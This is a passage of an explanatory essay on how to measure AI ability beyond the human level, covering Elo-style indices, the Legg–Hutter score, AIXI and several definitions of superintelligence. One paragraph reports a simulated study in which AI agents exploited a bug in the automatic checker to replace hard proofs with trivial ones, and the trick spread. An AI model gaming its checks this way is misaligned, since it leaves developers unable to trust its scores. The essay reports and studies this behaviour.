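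Other tests are much harder for a program like Astra. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed sending a machine into an unfamiliar kitchen to make coffee, which Astra cannot attempt without a robot. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and would accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues require long-term memory. AGI Society notes that no one had directly tested Astra on several of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

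There was also some doubt about which machine people were judging. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had then put it into a form a computer could check. AGI Society argues that abilities spread over several systems do not show that any one system has all of them. This is correct about Astra, though the distinction may not matter to a customer who can use both systems.

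The dispute matters less than it seems to for the study of intelligence above the human level. In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues observe that today's models already outperform people at many things but lack breadth. The first AGI will therefore exceed people at many tasks when it arrives, because it will qualify only once its weaker abilities have reached human level. There may never be a machine at about human level in everything.

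### Ranking machines against one another

Chess players solved part of the measurement problem long ago. Elo ratings depend only on the results of games, so they can keep rising after programs outplay every person. When a program rated 3,800 plays one rated 3,400, the 400-point gap predicts the same average score as it would between two amateurs.

Epoch AI's capabilities index is meant to do something similar for general ability. It statistically combines results from many tests, so models that took different tests can be placed on one scale if enough models took some of the same ones. When a test becomes too easy, a harder one can take its place. GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scores 162.5, give or take about three points.

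This method can also work above the human level, but it needs tests that the best models still fail, because a test on which every model scores 100 per cent cannot separate them. People can still write questions whose answers they know but models get wrong. When they no longer can, unsolved problems with checkable answers will help for some time. Contests between machines don't need such tests, but no single rating can describe a program like KataGo's attacker, which beat KataGo but lost to amateurs.

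### The Legg–Hutter score

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a scale that leaves people out altogether. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a chess opponent, that returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Υ is the agent's score, which cannot exceed 1.

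Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A does very well in the simplest environment and badly in the others, while agent B performs more evenly across all three.

| | First environment | Second | Third | Score | Score with weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
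| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6125 |

A's score is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025, slightly ahead of B's. But a program's length depends on the language used to write it or, in the theorists' terms, on the reference machine that runs it. In another language, the third environment might need one bit and the first might need three bits. The weights are then 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and B scores more than twice as much as A, although neither agent has changed.

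The choice of language matters here because an environment's weight depends exponentially on program length. Theorists usually dismiss this choice because any general-purpose language can imitate any other through an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length, so the two measures of length never differ by more than that fixed amount. An interpreter of a thousand bits hardly matters for a program of a billion bits. But a difference of two bits reversed the ranking of A and B, and a difference of a thousand bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^301.

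Researchers could agree on a very simple reference machine, but there are many, with no obvious best. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, mention instead restricting the sum to tasks that people care about, now or in future. That would make the score more relevant, but people would be choosing the questions again. They would still not set the top mark, which is the more important gain.

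The top of this scale is an ideal agent that Hutter named AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in and, like the score, gives simpler ones more weight. A hypothesis three bits longer than a rival starts with an eighth of the rival's probability. If AIXI then observes something that was certain under the longer hypothesis but had only a 1 in 16 chance under the shorter one, the longer one becomes twice as likely as the shorter one. After each update, AIXI looks far ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over all the hypotheses. It explores when it expects the knowledge to increase its total reward, so no one has to add curiosity as a separate motive.

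No agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI, though specialised agents will beat it in particular environments. But AIXI's behaviour, like the score, depends on the choice of reference machine. Hutter and Jan Leike proved in 2015 that a bad choice can make AIXI so sure of permanent punishment for leaving some fixed routine that it never leaves, and so never learns otherwise. AIXI is still optimal by the measure based on that machine, which is a reason to doubt the measure.

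No program can carry out AIXI's calculations or compute the score exactly. Programs can approximate AIXI more and more closely, but simple versions need enormously more computing for each small improvement. Researchers have instead made practical tests based on similar ideas. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed one that generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of very different ability and speed. A recent test called SuperARC generates puzzles of graded complexity, measured by program length. Such a test can keep producing harder puzzles after they become too difficult for any person, which exams made for people cannot do. Only experience could show whether an agent that does well on these tests would also be good at medicine or diplomacy.

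### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum that does not naturally stop at the human level, though they do not try to calculate anyone's score. They mark two rough points on this continuum. Their AGI is about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI must reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years, and take at most a tenth of the time. For 20,000 experts, that means doing 200,000 person-years of skilled work in a year or less.

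The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this rule, they could first build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever beat them. The authors also considered a stricter definition, under which a machine is an ASI if help from a large group of people would not improve its performance. Chess programs seem to have met this standard by about the mid-2010s. The authors rejected the definition partly because it suggests that people would have become obsolete, even though someone must still decide which results are worth having.

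Comparing the machine with a group repairs a weakness in Good's definition and in the levels of Morris and colleagues, which compare it only with individuals. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also uses groups of experts, and it offers a formula. For each family of tasks, it divides the machine's average lead by the uncertainty in that average, and requires the result to reach a threshold such as 2:

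m = average lead / (s / √n)

where s is how much the lead varies between tasks and n is the number of tasks. If the machine leads by an average of one point, s is 10 and there are 100 tasks, m is 1 and the machine fails. If the testers add 300 more tasks of the same kind and nothing else changes, m is 2 and it passes. The formula measures how sure people can be that there is a lead, and a tiny lead can be very certain. The scale has other requirements, including continued self-improvement, but this part of it does not measure how far above people a machine is.

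DeepMind's threshold requires a large lead over people, but nobody could run the test. Each problem would occupy the staff of a large company for ten years, and Genewein and colleagues accept that the test is useless as a benchmark. Work on open problems in mathematics provides a roughly similar comparison. Generations of specialists had worked on the hundred most-discussed of these problems, and AI helped to settle 32 of them in six months. AI may therefore already be near the threshold in mathematics. The comparison is unfair to people in one respect, because the problems they solved quickly never became famous as open ones. It also covers only one subject, while the definition requires the same superiority in virtually all subjects.

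### How a machine might get there

The study lists six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with more computing. Machines can take in information faster, think faster, and hold far more in working memory. They can move to new hardware, and their owners can copy them with all their memories or pause them for any length of time. Copies can also share what they have learned directly, for instance by averaging the changes each has made to its network. People can't share skills this way, so a surgeon has to teach every new surgeon from the beginning.

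With these advantages, running enough copies of a human-level system might be sufficient to reach the threshold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computing can do. Together these increase effective computing 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, a company that can run three human-level systems today could run 30,000 in four years, about as many as the experts in the threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and 30,000 copies of one mind might all get stuck at a point that some of 30,000 different people would get past.

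The study describes four routes from AGI to ASI, which can all operate at once.

| Route | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|
| More computing, larger models and more data | whether ability keeps rising with scale |
| New methods | nobody can forecast a breakthrough |
| Large groups of cooperating AGIs | how groups become more capable than their members |
| AI that improves AI | whether the process accelerates or soon fades |

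The last route is broader than Good's picture of a machine designing its successor. A system can also improve the next one by producing better training data, as AlphaZero did with its own games. Groups of agents can also divide their work more efficiently and use the resources they save to support more specialists, much as farming freed some people to do physics.

Even an ASI would have limits. It could not speed up a chemical reaction or a clinical trial, and it could not play provably perfect chess, because the number of possible games is too large. Genewein and colleagues admit that such limits tell us little about particular achievements. For example, a program can play chess well enough that nobody notices it isn't perfect. Nobody knows whether curing ageing is out of reach, like perfect chess, or achievable, like excellent chess.

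They also describe several obstacles that might stop progress earlier. One is the "abstraction barrier", the possibility that systems trained on human concepts cannot invent fundamentally new ones. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested testing for this by giving a system what Einstein knew in the early 1900s and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. This is a good test, but it uses a discovery that people have already made. A concept that no person has would be harder to evaluate, at least until it led to something people could check.

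Measurement is another obstacle. Developers improve a system by testing it and keeping what raises the score, so if nobody can measure general ability above the human level, improvement there may stall or go wrong. In one experiment the study describes, a group of AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and the scores no longer measured mathematical ability. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the others. Genewein and colleagues hope that AI systems could referee one another, provided that the referees don't join in the cheating.

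### Speed of learning as the measure

Some researchers think it is a mistake to want general intelligence at all. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, (2026) argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever. They say that Carlsen is not good at chess compared with a computer, and that people think he is good only because they are all bad at it.

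Another proposed goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Testers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This measure has an advantage above the human range, because testers can time two machines learning a task at which every person would score zero.

Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Sullivan's argument that people could understand any superior mind has the same problem. But these limits apply to every machine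 as well, so if "general" means good at a large fraction of all possible problems, nothing will ever be general. The word is more useful for comparing a person with a chess program.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is better than any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. The vast majority of those problems have no pattern to learn. Real problems usually do, which is why the Legg–Hutter score gives simple ones more weight. Their stronger argument is that a specialist will normally beat a generalist with the same resources at the specialist's own task. AlphaZero, for example, needed a separately trained copy for each game. But a general system such as Claude, which writes programs and answers everyday questions, could still become good enough at a speciality to outdo every human specialist.

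The paper leaves problems with its measure unresolved. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in far less time than any person does, but it played 4.9 million games in three days, while a professional who played ten games a day for forty years would play only 146,000. Whether the machine or the person ranks as the faster learner therefore depends on whether testers measure time or count games. The ranking also depends on the standard testers choose, because one learner may reach a modest standard first and then stop improving while a slower one continues to improve.

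Goldfeder and colleagues' definition also relies partly on the human standard. It still requires the system to exceed people at everything people do, so human performance remains the minimum, though no longer the maximum. It counts other tasks only if they have "utility", which the paper deliberately leaves undefined but which presumably means usefulness to people.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

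Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a more basic objection in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do, but this doesn't settle which of them is smarter. Kelly expected machines to have many different mixtures of abilities, some stronger than ours in places, that could not all be ranked on a single scale.

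The uneven profiles of AI models support Kelly's premise, as do agents A and B, since each is better at something and their ranking depends entirely on the weights. But Kelly's conclusion does not follow, because one mind can still be superior to another in every dimension. A third agent that scored 0.95, 0.7 and 0.9 in the three environments would beat both A and B in each, so it would rank first whatever the weights or the reference machine. DeepMind's definition of ASI is close to this standard, since it requires superiority in virtually all tasks and does not depend on a total score.

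Separate abilities can also rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the abilities of many AI systems were highly correlated with the amount of computing used in their first stage of training. One number, such as Epoch AI's index, can then summarise much of what a system can do. The correlation might weaken, though, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. Much more of it could push mathematics and programming far ahead of other abilities.

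Kelly's objection is strongest against the idea that a machine's place on one scale determines whether it is safe or dangerous. To outmanoeuvre people, a machine might need only to plan, persuade and write software better than they can, even if it were worse than a child at folding laundry. A list of particular abilities is therefore more useful than a total score for judging danger, but it is hard to know whether the list is complete. KataGo seemed better than people at every part of Go until someone tested it with a ring of stones and exposed a weakness.
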